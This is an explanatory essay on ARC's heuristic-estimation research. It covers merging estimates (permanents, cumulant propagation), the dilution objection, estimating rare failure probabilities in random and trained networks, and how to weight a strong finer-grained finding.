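A formula can sometimes merge two estimates without a full analysis of the arguments behind them. One example involves estimating the *permanent* of a table of numbers. The permanent is found by choosing one entry from each row, no two from the same column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for every possible choice. If the first row is 8 and 4 and the second is 2 and 1, the permanent is $8\times1+4\times2=16$. A large table has far too many choices to add up, so researchers have to estimate its permanent.

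One estimate multiplies the number of choices by the average of each row, which gives $2\times6\times1.5=18$. The same calculation with columns gives $2\times5\times2.5=25$. Using the overall average for both factors gives $2\times3.75^2=28.1$. All three are too high, so no ordinary average of them can be right. But ARC describes a merged estimate that multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the overall one:

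$$\frac{18\times25}{28.1}=16.$$

This is exact here because the second row is a fixed fraction of the first. The formula resembles the corrected version of Thorn's rule for overlapping reference classes, which also divides by an overall figure.

Such formulas can fail badly. Christiano, Neyman and Xu used the same formula to estimate the total weight of all the round trips through a set of points. When a few connections had enormous weights, it did much worse than the crudest estimate. The chance of drawing one heavy connection twice affected both pieces of evidence, but the formula treated them as independent. Allowing for repeated draws improved the estimate.

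A general method would need some standard for a good merger. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If blending in a $K=2$ estimate would improve a $K=3$ estimate, then the $K=2$ estimate helps predict the error at $K=3$. A merger that met this standard would therefore have $C=A$ in the formula for two estimates with related errors, and the coarser estimate would get no weight. A $K=3$ analysis already tracks everything that a $K=2$ analysis does, so if blending them helped, the finer analysis must have used some of that information badly.

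The obvious way to meet this standard is linear regression, which chooses weights that leave the error uncorrelated with every estimate. But ARC found that for some simple estimation problems, computing the exact weights is as hard as problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable, and it knows of no reliable approximation.

The weights can also give unreasonable estimates. For random two-by-two tables with entries that average zero, the best weights are 0.8 for the row and column estimates and −0.4 for the overall one. For a table with one 10 and three zeros, these weights give an estimated permanent of −5, although a table without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

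Cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced as a partial solution, has a similar flaw when it tracks only some of the covariances. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and $Y$ has a covariance of 0.9 with both of the others. If the method sets the untracked covariance of $X$ and $Z$ to zero, it estimates the average of $(X-2Y+Z)^2$ as $6-3.6-3.6=-1.2$, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Assuming that $X$ and $Z$ are related only through $Y$ gives them a covariance of 0.81 and raises the estimate to 0.42. Nobody has an efficient rule that fills such gaps sensibly in general, so merging explanations is still mostly a goal, although anyone can already weight them.

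### The dilution objection

The case against weighting is strongest when a finer explanation includes a real mechanism that the coarser one leaves out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu discuss an example from number theory, which is to estimate how many pairs of consecutive numbers below a million are both prime. About one number in 14 in this range is prime, so treating the primality of each number as independent gives roughly 5,200 pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Averaging the two answers would give an absurd prediction of 2,600 pairs.

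The same thing can happen with a rare failure. Suppose a network causes an accident only when two of its internal checks miss the same dangerous input, and each check misses one input in 1,000. A coarse explanation treats the misses as independent and predicts one accident per million inputs. A finer explanation traces both checks to a shared neuron. When one check misses an input, the other misses it half the time, so the true rate is 500 accidents per million. Averaging the two predictions equally gives about 250 per million, half the true rate, and giving the finer explanation a weight of only 0.1 gives about 51.

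Averaging can also overstate the danger. Suppose the shared neuron instead makes each check especially reliable when the other fails, so that the true rate is one per billion. The equal average is then about half an accident per million, which is 500 times too high. In general, if the finer estimate is right, giving it a weight of $w$ can understate a rate by at most a factor of $1/w$, but can overstate it by any factor. Averaging on a logarithmic scale would make the two errors more equal, but the estimate would still be 22 times too low in the first case and 32 times too high in the second.

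The usual way of choosing weights makes this harder to notice. Predicting 250 accidents per million when the truth is 500 is an error of 0.025 percentage points. An error of one percentage point in a 10% rate adds 1,600 times as much to the mean squared error. Weights that minimise the total error over many outputs will therefore mostly reflect the common events, even if they make predictions of rare ones worse.

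However, if a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the shared neuron works as described, the equal average of 250 per million is the correct expected rate. The objection applies when the researcher has good evidence for the mechanism but still uses a weight based on how finer analyses usually perform.

### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues tested how well cumulant propagation with $K=3$ estimates small probabilities. They used random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 for sums above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the sum exceeds 3. They grouped 205 sets of random weights by the size of this probability and measured the error relative to it.

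The same amount of computation would run 5,695 inputs through a network. With that many, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. For events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000, the analysis with $K=3$ had a relative error under 30%. Sampling would have a relative error of about 1,000%, because it usually finds no events and occasionally finds one, which it counts as 1 in 5,695. The analysis remained more accurate than sampling and three other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,700.

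The method may have beaten sampling for reasons other than its use of third-order statistics, but a small calculation suggests why fine structure can matter most in the tails. A normally distributed variable is above its mean 50% of the time and more than three standard deviations above it 0.135% of the time. If the distribution is slightly skewed, with a standardised third-order cumulant of 0.3, a common approximation gives 48% and 0.31% instead. The skew hardly changes the probability of the common event but more than doubles that of the rare one.

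A $K=2$ analysis, which assumes no skew, could therefore estimate averages well and still underestimate a tail probability by more than half. A blend that gave it equal weight would lose half of the correction.

### From random networks to trained ones

These networks all had random weights. Training selects weights that lower the loss, so it can strengthen any higher-order statistics that help lower it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a network with one hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights. Even there, ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work, because the largest cumulants are not necessarily the low-order ones.

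Selection also biases the errors of an analysis in one direction. Suppose an analysis accounts for 90% of the variance in loss among random networks, and the omitted 10% is unrelated to the rest, so the estimates need no shrinkage. If a researcher then picks the network with the lowest loss out of 1,000, its loss will be low partly because the omitted part was favourable. On average, the analysis will overestimate this network's loss by about one typical error. Picking one network in 1,000 is only 10 bits of selection, and ARC's ten-parameter network seems to have had about 40. Weights or corrections fitted to unselected networks don't account for this bias.

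Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part. They take the idea from the mathematician Terence Tao's work on structure and randomness and leave the details for later. If the division works, the blending weights learned on random networks might carry over to errors from the random part, but they would have no obvious bearing on errors in describing the structure.

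Finding that structure will probably require a record of the training process. ARC hopes to build each explanation alongside the network, using about as much computation as training. This is still a long way off for all but the smallest networks. ARC has studied a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It has identified what several of the neurons compute, but has not turned this into an accuracy estimate that can compete with sampling.

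In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives a less than 50% chance that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Letting a strong finding stand

The dilution objection depends on a fixed weight, but weights can vary with the case. A researcher could record each network's width and depth, the gap between the coarser and finer estimates, and whether the finer analysis traced two checks to a shared neuron. A regression on networks with known failure rates would then show when the finer estimate should get nearly all the weight.

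Fitting the regression requires a large collection of trained networks similar to the one in question, with an accurate failure rate for each. Measuring a rate of one per million to within about 10% by sampling takes 100 million inputs per network. Even then, the regression can account only for the kinds of mechanism that its features describe. If a new network fails in some other way, the regression will give it the weight for an ordinary network.

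A heavy-tailed prior doesn't require a list of mechanisms, because it shrinks any sufficiently extreme finding very little. Suppose that finer analyses usually change a failure rate by a factor of about two, and that their errors are about as large. If the coarse estimate is one accident per million and the finer estimate is 500 per million, a normal prior on the logarithmic scale would move the finer estimate halfway back to the coarse one, to 22 per million. A $t$ prior with three degrees of freedom would move it only to about 360 per million.

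The $t$ prior gives this answer because the calculation assumes the finer analysis almost never makes an extreme error. If it sometimes does, a huge gap between the two estimates may only mean that the finer analysis is wrong, as it was in some narrow, deep networks. The researcher therefore needs to know how often it makes such errors.

Suppose that one network in 100 has a shared neuron that raises the rate to 500 per million, and that the finer analysis always detects it. If the analysis also reports such a neuron in one in 100 of the other networks, a report is right only about half the time, and the expected rate is about 250 per million, the same as the equal average that looked like dilution. If it makes false reports in only one in 10,000 of the other networks, the expected rate is 495 per million. The researcher could also test the finding directly by disabling the reported neuron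 and seeing whether the two checks still miss the same inputs.
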